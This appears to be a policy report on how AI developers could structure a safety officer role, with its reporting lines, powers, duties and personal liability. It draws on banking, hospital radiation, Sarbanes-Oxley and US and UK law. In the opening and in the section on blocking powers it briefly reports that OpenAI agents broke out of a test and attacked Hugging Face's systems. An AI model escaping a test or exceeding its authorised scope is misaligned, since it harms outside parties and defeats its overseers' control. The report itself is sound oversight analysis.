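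In late September OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. So a company that puts safety under research can still withhold a model. How much Jain's view counted is unclear, because CBS News attributes the decision to the company as a whole. OpenAI's leaders also had their own reasons to be careful, because the company had spent the summer explaining how its models broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

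### Evidence from bank risk officers

Banks have tried several reporting lines, and researchers have compared the results. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the risk functions of more than 70 large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, was among the five best-paid people and earned a large fraction of the chief executive's pay. It also scored higher if its board had an active risk committee with members who had worked in banking.

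The main outcome was tail risk, defined as a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. Banks that scored higher before the 2007–08 financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. Over the full 1995–2010 period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

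That score mostly reflects the officer's rank and pay. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied the reporting line itself in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), which drew on a sample of 372 US banks. In 2007 and 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Their better results were generally smaller losses.

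The same study found that the usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had either no clear relation or a negative relation to a bank's performance in the crisis. Directors can be independent of management and still press for growth. A reporting line to the board probably helps only when some directors want to hear bad news.

Neither study shows that a strong risk officer makes a bank safer. Cautious owners and chief executives tend to lend carefully, and they are also more likely to hire a senior risk officer and let that person speak to the board. Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 10% in a crisis and 50 bold ones each lose 40%, whatever their risk officers do. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have strong risk officers, the banks with strong officers lose 16% on average and the others lose 34%, a gap of 18 percentage points that the officers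 did not cause.

Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in caution between banks. The comparison can still mislead if a new chief executive cuts risky lending and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

These results are also hard to apply to AI. Share prices are a reasonable measure of whether a bank's risk control worked, because its shareholders lose money when loans go bad, but harm from an AI model may fall mostly on people who own no shares in the developer. The bank studies give moderate support for making an AI safety officer senior and giving the officer a reporting line to the board. They don't show that such a line can replace an assessor whom the company did not choose, which was the remedy in the Gujarat experiment.

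### The Federal Reserve's rule

The US Federal Reserve requires bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer (12 CFR 252.33). The officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks.

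The officer oversees the setting of risk limits for the whole bank and monitors whether the bank stays within them. The officer also reports weaknesses and emerging risks to the committee and is responsible for getting weaknesses fixed promptly. The committee must meet at least quarterly, and its chair must be independent of the bank's management.

The rule does not give the officer a veto over a loan or a new product. Most of the officer's influence comes from the limits. A trader who wants to exceed a limit has to argue against a number that the bank adopted before anyone knew which deal it would block.

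An AI developer could adopt the double reporting line almost unchanged. The limits are harder to copy, because nobody can yet measure a model's danger the way a bank measures its exposure in dollars. A developer can still set some limits in advance, such as a test score above which a model needs a second review before it goes to customers.

### What the officer may see

The narrowest form of access is to give the officer only the finished risk report. This protects secrets and saves time, and it may be enough for a model that differs little from the last one. But unlike the raw results, the report doesn't let the officer check how hard the testers tried, because a careless test and a thorough one can both end in the sentence "we found no dangerous behaviour".

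The widest form of access adds internal chat, incident logs, models that only staff use, and conversations with any researcher. Early warnings often appear there before anyone writes them up. But wider access raises the risk of leaks, and researchers may write less in their messages if they know the officer reads them.

OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are a useful comparison, and they allow generous technical access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations whose staff would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

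Access to people is much tighter. A report by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, describes the terms for one assessor, Apollo Research. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

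Even if these limits are justified for outsiders, they would be hard to defend for a safety officer, who is an employee with the same duty of confidentiality as the researchers. The officer should have access by default rather than on request, because people can only request files they know exist. If the company wants to withhold something, it can write down the refusal and send a copy to the board committee.

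The officer also needs to receive the evidence early enough to review it. An officer who gets two hundred pages of test results the evening before a launch can hardly review them. A company can set a minimum reading period, say five working days, that begins only when the officer has the complete file.

A safety officer with access to every file still depends on colleagues to say which ones to open. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote an open letter to the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way the company handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*.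 If the researchers are right about the fear, any safety officer there will hear less from colleagues, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### Advising, co-signing and blocking

An officer may have the power to advise on a launch, co-sign it or block it. Both co-signing and blocking powers let the officer stop a launch. But if the officer does nothing, a launch that requires a co-signature can't proceed, while one the officer only has the power to block can.

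| Officer's power | If the officer objects | If the officer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The launch can go ahead | The launch goes ahead |
| Co-sign | The launch waits | The launch waits |
| Block | The launch stops | The launch goes ahead |

An officer who only advises can voice a weak suspicion, because someone else weighs it against everything the company knows. But busy leaders can ignore advice without facing any consequences. OpenAI uses a committee of advisers. In 2025 it moved all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a spokesperson said in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

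Co-signing, which Anthropic requires of its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive for Risk Reports, is the safest choice if the officer might stay silent. But it makes the officer partly responsible for the decision, so an officer who has signed will find it awkward to report later that the model was never safe.

An officer with the power to block releases can leave routine launches alone and concentrate on the few that matter. But every block requires a confrontation, and an officer who is overworked or frightened lets a model through by not acting.

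American hospitals have a version of the blocking power that rests on federal law. Under 10 CFR 35.24, a rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a hospital with a licence to use radioactive material on patients must appoint a radiation safety officer. The officer agrees in writing to be responsible for carrying out the radiation protection programme, and the hospital must set out the officer's authority and duties in writing too. It must also give the officer enough authority, time and resources to:

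1. identify radiation safety problems;
2. start, recommend or provide corrective action;
3. stop unsafe operations;
4. verify that the corrective action took place.

The power to check the repair is easy to overlook. Without it, an officer who has stopped the work has to take a colleague's word that it is safe to start again.

The hospital rule only partly fits AI companies, for two reasons. A radiation safety officer can compare a worker's dose with a legal limit, generally 5 rem a year. There is no such limit for AI models, so an AI officer with the same power would find it harder to justify using it. The AI officer would also face far more resistance, because stopping a frontier model may delay the company's main product for months, while stopping a treatment delays a few patients.

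The rule fits better when something is already going wrong. If an agent in a test starts attacking outside systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, someone must be able to shut the test down at any hour without calling a meeting. A mistaken stop would then lose only a few hours of computing. A developer could let its safety officer halt any test, training run or internal use without anyone else's approval, and require the officer's signature for a release.

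### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At OpenAI, the strongest power to stop a release belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *Who is Zico Kolter?*, a late-2025 Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, the committee has four members and can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, said it can ask for delays until certain safeguards are in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

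The committee gained some legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed it to adopt a new for-profit structure. OpenAI promised that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he could attend all company board meetings and see the information that board receives about safety decisions. The terms Delaware announced, which are firmer than Kolter's description, let the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

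In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He keeps his government post but will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, someone who believes this has much to gain from a justified objection, so he is less likely than most directors to keep quiet.

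The committee's independence has limits. At the time of the Associated Press report, its three members other than Kolter also sat on the OpenAI board, and Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The committee also needs people to read test results. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, said he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

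Legal power may also prove weaker than it seems when a board uses it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to resign, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute was about his candour with the board, not a particular model. Still, a committee that halted a very valuable release could face the same opposition from staff and investors, and its members presumably know this.

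### Making safety committees mandatory

Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board safety committee. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had each adopted an unusual corporate structure in the name of a public purpose, and concluded that these structures created conflicts of their own. A standard, legally required committee would take over the job that founders had tried to do with custom-made structures.

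A law requiring a committee would have clear advantages. The conditions set by California and Delaware apply only to OpenAI, and a developer that sets up a committee voluntarily can usually abolish it. A law would also prevent companies from saving time by going without one.

Much would depend on who sits on the committee. As Fan and Nguyen explain, venture capital firms that invest in a startup commonly insist on seats on its board. If lawmakers require a committee but don't specify who can serve on it, it could consist of three investors reviewing a launch that will affect the value of their own shares. It would be sensible to adopt the Federal Reserve's requirement for an independent chair. The law should also apply to any company that trains frontier models, because one that covers only startups would miss Google and Meta.

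A committee is a poor substitute for an officer because its members have other jobs and can't follow every test. A law could require both, with the officer reporting to the committee, as at the banks.

### Who may override the officer, and what goes on record

The officer is best protected from pressure if nobody can override an objection to a release. But then nobody can correct the officer's mistakes, and the company will be tempted to appoint someone who never objects. If the chief executive can override the officer without anyone else's agreement, mistakes are quick to correct, but the officer can in effect only advise against a launch.

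Giving the decision to a board committee avoids both problems but adds some delay. The officer's objection would stand until the committee had heard both sides, and the committee would have a deadline, perhaps a week, so that it could not block a product indefinitely by failing to meet. The chief executive might keep the power to release without waiting for the committee when delay is itself dangerous, such as when the release repairs a safeguard that attackers are already getting around. The company would then have to inform the committee within a day.

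The company should record the objection and the decision to override it before the launch, because people tend to improve their reasons afterwards with what they have since learned. The officer would state the objection and the evidence for it. Whoever overrides it would sign a separate statement giving the reasons, any conditions on the release and the results that would lead the company to withdraw the model. An auditor could later compare the two statements with what happened.

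Both documents should go to the committee automatically. If the officer has to choose whether to send them, sending one becomes a complaint about the chief executive, and the officer will save such complaints for the worst cases. The Federal Reserve's rule similarly requires a bank board's risk committee to keep full records of its proceedings, including its risk management decisions.

Outsiders cannot tell whether any of this works if the records stay secret. Christiano wrote that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that others can verify, yet the committee he joined does not disclose whether it has ever stopped a model. A company could publish each year how many objections its officer raised, how many delayed a release and how many a superior overrode, without revealing anything about the models. Managers might then persuade the officer to withdraw objections before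 they are counted, so the figures should include withdrawn objections.

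## Writing the officer's personal duties

An officer with the power to stop a release can still choose not to use it. A personal duty limits that choice, but only if someone can later tell whether the officer met it. A duty that says only "The officer is responsible for safety" is too vague for anyone to judge whether the officer is complying.

### Five kinds of duty

The broadest duty is to carry out the safety framework. Suppose the framework requires every model to be tested for bioweapons risk before release, and one ships without the test. The officer is in breach if they never scheduled it. If they scheduled it and the head of research cancelled it, the head of research is at fault, unless the officer knew and kept quiet. So the clause should cover what the officer can control, which is arranging the required steps, checking that they happened and reporting any that didn't.

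A duty to inform the board needs a list of events the officer must report and a deadline for reporting them. The officer breaches it by knowing of a listed event and failing to tell the board on time. An officer who never opens the incident log, and so doesn't know about the events in it, doesn't breach the duty by failing to report them. A company can extend the duty to anything the officer would have known from reading the files they received. But the officer is then responsible for missing a warning on page 180 of a report, and will need staff to help read long reports.

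According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, California requires most critical safety incidents to be reported to the authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York replaces the 15-day deadline with 72 hours. These deadlines apply to the company, which may learn of an incident through an engineer several hours before the officer hears of it. It is fairer to start the officer's own deadline when the report reaches them, and to give every employee a separate duty to pass such reports on. The EU Code of Practice also requires an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The officer's duty should include these later reports because they are easier to forget than the first one.

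A duty to object is easier to enforce if it requires the officer to file a written position on every release, supporting it, objecting to it or explaining what evidence is missing. An officer who files nothing is then in breach, whatever they thought of the release. Under the more obvious wording, which requires the officer to object to any release they believe is unsafe, proving a breach would mean proving what the officer believed.

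The last kind of duty is to certify that a statement is true. Whoever writes it has to decide how much the officer must have got wrong:

- Under the strictest version, any false statement is a breach.
- Under a middle version, a false statement is a breach if the officer did not take reasonable care to check it.
- Under the most lenient version, a false statement is a breach only if the officer knew it was false.

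The lenient version gives officers a reason to avoid looking for problems. The strict version would deter sensible people from signing any statement about a model's dangers, because even good tests miss some of them. The middle version suits AI best, but someone has to decide what counts as reasonable care.

### Process and outcome

A duty of outcome requires that no harm occurs, and a duty of process requires the officer to follow a sound procedure. The public cares about outcomes, but they are a poor measure of an officer when serious harm is rare. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it is approved carelessly and a 0.2% chance if it is approved carefully. After ten releases, a careless officer has a 90% chance of a clean record and a careful one has a 98% chance, so a board could hardly tell them apart by their records.

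Duties of process have their own problem, which is that an officer can complete every step without thinking. Psychologists have run many experiments on when having to explain oneself improves judgement. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed them and found that only some kinds of accountability help. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that:

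1. has views they do not know;
2. cares about accuracy;
3. cares about how they reach a judgement rather than about a particular result;
4. is reasonably well informed;
5. has a legitimate reason to ask.

The first condition comes partly from an experiment in Tetlock's *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983). Participants gave their views on controversial political issues. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose politics they didn't know. Participants who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated views towards the listener's, while those who didn't gave more complex answers that took account of objections.

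Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) found that people who had to justify a position only after committing themselves to it mostly produced arguments in its favour. Simonson and Staw (1992) studied people who had invested in a product that then did badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their next decision put less additional money into the product than those who expected to be judged on the decision's results.

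A safety officer at an AI company usually knows what the chief executive thinks of a launch, and often has to defend a model that they approved months earlier. Both conditions make impartial judgment harder. Having each approver write separate reasons, as suggested earlier for joint approvals, would help, as would having someone with no stake in the launch question the officer.

Later experiments make the case for process accountability less clear. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people learn to predict a result from several clues. People held accountable for their process did better than those held accountable for outcomes when each clue added separately to the prediction, but this advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Evidence about an AI model is often interdependent in this way. For example, skill at finding software flaws may be tolerable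 in a model that cannot act without supervision, but much less so in one that can.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) is a more serious challenge, because its experiment ran for ten months with more than a thousand forecasters. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning or both. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning made people better at sharing what they knew, and accountability for both kept much of each advantage.

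The forecasters got regular feedback because the events they predicted soon happened or didn't. A safety officer who relies on disasters for feedback gets almost none, but could instead make predictions that the company can check within weeks, such as the chance that outside testers will defeat a model's safeguards within 30 days of release. After 20 or 30 predictions, the board would know whether the officer tends to be overconfident. The company would get some of the benefit of outcome accountability without blaming the officer for bad luck.

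### What AI laws ask of individuals

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 all put their safety duties on the company, and none gives a safety officer a personal duty. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 1047 changed a good deal between drafts. Its April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to designate senior personnel to make sure that employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol. Before training a model, the developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a weapon of mass destruction. If so, the developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, the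 chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a yearly certification of compliance. Another draft put the yearly certification under penalty of perjury as well.

The word "perjury" caused an uproar. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes how Y Combinator, an investor in startups that opposed the bill, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail. Perjury in California requires wilfully stating something known to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The April draft also protected a developer that made a good-faith error about a model if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

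The sponsor of SB 1047 dropped the perjury clause in August. Certifications became "statements of compliance", according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote while working for a group that supported the bill. Existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still have applied to these statements.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the requirements for senior personnel and a signature but required more detail from the signer. The yearly statement had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including which materials they had read, what testing supported the statement and how to contact any third parties they had relied on. It also had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not prevent a critical harm.

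The final bill therefore put the signer at less legal risk but required a more useful statement. Investigators could check whether the officer had read the listed materials, whereas a bare claim of compliance gives them little to verify. The bill had one obvious weakness as a safeguard on releases, because the first statement could be filed up to 30 days after the model went into use.

SB 53, which California enacted a year later, dropped the requirements for designated personnel and a signature. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. A company could meet that requirement by describing a committee. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.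 This is close to the middle version of certification above, but it applies to the company rather than an officer.

New York followed a similar path. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article and dropped the requirement to designate senior personnel. A large developer must instead give the state the names of a main contact and two backups. The main contact is responsible for receiving official inquiries and could be a junior lawyer.

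These laws define a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, which may also confuse readers. In New York and Illinois, a person can be an individual or a company. The definition doesn't cover employees who work on a model, because the developer is whoever trains it, and the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates.

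Illinois comes closest to requiring an officer. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the yearly audit must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". That phrase nearly matches one in the audit rules of SB 1047. But the Illinois section on frameworks and audits does not separately require companies to designate anyone. A company without a safety officer can expect criticism in the auditor's report, which it must publish with redactions. The lead auditor, who comes from outside the company, must personally sign to certify the results, but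 no one at the developer has to.

| Law | Status | Role for a named person |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | Amended before passage | Senior personnel ensure that staff follow the protocol; chief technology officer or above signs a yearly certification |
| SB 1047, final text | Vetoed September 2024 | The same senior personnel; the signer also explains how they verified compliance |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | None |
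| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Three contacts, the first of whom receives official inquiries |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Points of contact; auditor assesses the designation and power of senior personnel |

The White House Accord gives no individual a specific duty. If Congress follows that approach in the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that resembles the Accord, the act will also bind only companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, puts its duties on developers too.

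For now, a company that wants its officer to have personal duties has to create them itself, in an employment contract, a board resolution or its safety framework. The choice matters because all three state laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If a company writes "the officer will inform the board within 24 hours" into its framework and the officer takes a week, the company may have broken the law. That risk makes the promise more credible to outsiders, but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. Lawmakers could remove that reason by requiring every framework to name the officer's duties.

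### Statements of responsibilities in British finance

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime shows how a law can require precise duties without listing them all. It began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. When a firm asks the regulators to approve a senior manager, it must submit a statement of responsibilities setting out the parts of the business that person will manage. If the job changes significantly, the firm must submit a new statement.

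The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as protecting the independence of the risk function, and a firm has to allocate every one that applies to it. Banks must also keep a map showing how the managers' responsibilities fit together, and must ensure that each area of the business has a senior manager with overall responsibility for it. Without that last rule, each manager could negotiate a narrow statement of responsibilities, leaving no one responsible for the risky work.

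To establish that a senior manager breached their duty, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The duty is mainly one of process, so a bad outcome alone is not a breach, though investigations usually start after one. A manager who breaches the duty can be held personally liable.

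AI developers could adopt the documents almost unchanged. A dated map with a name beside each risk would have made the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team easier to settle. The standard of reasonable steps would be harder to copy. Bank managers and their regulators can draw on decades of practice to decide what is reasonable, while AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023 and still rewrite them often.

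### Certification under Sarbanes-Oxley

The United States took a different approach after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the chief financial officer of every public company sign a certification with each quarterly and annual report. Each of them states that:

1. they have reviewed the report;
2. as far as they know, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of an important fact;
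3. as far as they know, the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
4. they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them;
5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud involving managers.

The second and third statements cover results, but only as far as the officer knows them. The fourth makes the officer responsible for the system that is supposed to inform them, which keeps them from benefiting too much from ignorance. Many chief executives ask the managers below them to sign similar statements about the divisions they run. A safety officer could do the same, so that the person who ran the cyberattack tests signs for those results and the officer signs for the whole.

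It is hard to tell whether certification made company reports more honest. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) measured how far companies used accounting judgements to flatter their profits. This increased steadily from 1987 until the Act passed, and then fell. But companies began to rely more on changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending to reach a profit target. This kept the accounts accurate but may have left shareholders worse off.

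The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and limited what else auditors could sell to their clients, so the fall can't all be credited to certification. A cleaner test came in June 2002, a month before the Act, when the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. If an oath gave investors new information, share prices should have moved when companies filed it. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no clear reaction. Hirtle (2006) studied only bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose, especially at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge. AI developers are also hard for outsiders to judge, so Hirtle's result is mildly encouraging. But both studies measured what investors believed, not whether the reports became more accurate.

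Statements about internal controls have been less reliable. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. The chief executives had signed certifications throughout, but only a minority of the companies had disclosed the weaknesses at the time, and that share fell over the years.

Moving the signature from the bottom of a certification form to the top may not make people more honest. The 2012 paper that made this idea famous was retracted in 2021 because one of its datasets was fabricated. A larger study in 2020, by a team that included the original authors, had already failed to find the effect.

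An AI company should expect even less from certification if the officer certifies that a model is safe. Accounts follow detailed standards and an outside auditor checks them, but there is no comparable standard for a safe model. The officer can more usefully certify facts, such as which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, and who objected. The findings on profits also suggest that staff may adjust whatever the officer does not certify. For example, if the officer certifies only that a model passed its tests, staff may choose easier tests.

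### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose a company's framework contains the sentence "The officer shall ensure models are safe." The officer cannot comply, because no model is perfectly safe and other people build and release it. After an accident, the company can claim that the officer broke the rule. Until then, nobody can show that the officer is breaking it. The company could replace the sentence with four duties:

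1. *Confirm the tests.* Before each release, and before staff begin to use a new model widely, the officer signs a list of the tests that the framework requires. The list gives the exact version of the model that each test covered and names any test that is missing.
2. *Take a position.* At least two working days before the decision, the officer sends the decision-makers and the board committee a signed opinion that supports the release, objects to it or names the evidence still needed. The opinion discusses the most worrying result and predicts at least one thing that the company can check within 30 days.
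3. *Inform the board.* Within 24 hours of learning of an override, a failed safeguard or a departure from the framework, the officer tells the committee's chair in writing.
4. *Handle incidents.* Within 24 hours of receiving a report of a possible incident, the officer records whether the law requires the company to notify anyone, and why. If it does, the officer files the notice before the legal deadline. If someone may be in imminent danger, the officer does both at once.

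An auditor could check each duty from records that the company already has or could easily keep.

| Duty | What the auditor compares | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the tests | The signed list and the test logs | The list includes a test that never ran, or omits a missing one |
| Take a position | The date of the opinion and the date of the decision | The opinion is late, absent or silent on the most worrying result |
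| Inform the board | The officer's messages and the chair's | The officer knew of a listed event and did not report it in time |
| Handle incidents | Staff reports, the officer's record and the notices filed | A report has no recorded decision, or a required notice is late |

Suppose a release is due on Friday. On Wednesday the research team replaces the model with a slightly better version, and nobody repeats the cyberattack tests. An officer who signs a list showing those tests as complete for the new version has breached the first duty, even if the model never hurts anyone.

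A more careful officer lists the tests as missing and objects. The officer's Tuesday opinion covered the old version, so the company has to postpone the decision by a couple of days or override the officer. The chief executive overrides the officer, who informs the committee's chair the same evening. If an attacker later uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, this officer has met every duty so far, and the committee will have the chief executive's decision in writing.

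The four duties largely don't cover errors of judgment. An officer could run every test, write a thoughtful opinion and still be wrong about a dangerous model. A company can replace an officer whose predictions are repeatedly wrong, but it should be slow to call a reasonable mistake a breach of duty. An officer who expects punishment for honest errors will learn to object to everything or to write opinions that take no position.

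## Attaching personal liability to the post

An officer who neglects the duties described above can lose the job, and personal liability makes the consequences more severe. The American state AI laws impose no personal liability on safety officers, but an officer can already be liable under older law in a few circumstances.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law decides what their officers owe the company. Directors of Delaware corporations have long had a duty of oversight, which means they must try to find out about serious problems and respond to them. The Delaware Court of Chancery extended that duty to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023).

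Shareholders of McDonald's sued David Fairhurst, its head of human resources. They alleged that his department ignored complaints of sexual harassment for years, that he told the directors nothing about them, and that he harassed employees himself. The court held that an officer must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that bring problems to light, and must deal with warning signs or report them upward. This duty generally covers only the officer's own area, but an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it just because it concerns another department.

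Liability requires bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. The officer must have consciously failed to set up an information system or consciously ignored a warning. A safety officer who reads that a new model helped testers plan a cyberattack, and hides the report because the launch is next week, could well be acting in bad faith. If the officer instead studies the report and wrongly concludes that the attack would have failed, Delaware law protects them from liability for that mistake.

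Even officers who act in bad faith may never pay damages. The claim belongs to the company, so people harmed by a model cannot bring it. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but they must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. The McDonald's shareholders had done neither, so the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) ended their case against Fairhurst on March 1, five weeks after the ruling on officers.

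The position for AI companies is much the same. According to *Corporate Governance 2026*, a guide by practising lawyers (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026), officers and directors are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they take part in the wrongdoing or completely neglect their supervisory duties. It is also unclear whether a head of safety two levels below an executive would count as an officer.

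### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

American criminal law is harsher in a few industries. The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors found rodents in Acme's Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972, though conditions had improved somewhat. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

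The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Under the federal food and drug law, prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he knew about the rodents in Baltimore or took any part in the violation. A 1970 government warning about similar conditions in Philadelphia hurt his defence. Largely the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities, so he had reason to know that delegating wasn't working.

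Under the doctrine, a defendant can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation. If Congress wrote a similar offence into an AI law, this defence would be strong for a safety officer who can only advise on a release but weak for one who can block it. Officers with the power to block a release would therefore face greater legal risk, and some candidates might prefer a post without that power.

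Three justices dissented because, in their view, the trial judge had in effect told the jury to find Park guilty if they thought him responsible, without explaining what "responsible" meant. A legislature that copies the doctrine should define the term, particularly because the penalties can include jail. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

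The doctrine applies only where a statute creates an offence that requires no guilty knowledge. No American AI law has created such an offence for company officers.

### Britain's duty of responsibility

The British regime for senior managers in finance falls between these two standards. Under its reasonable-steps test, a manager can be liable for carelessness but not for a bad outcome alone.

Parliament created the regime because hardly any senior bankers had been held accountable for the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission, quoted by the Bank of England, found that they had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The original plan would have presumed managers responsible unless they proved otherwise. Yonge, Howse and Harding recount in *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability* that the government dropped that presumption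 in October 2015, before the regime began. The regulator therefore has to prove its case.

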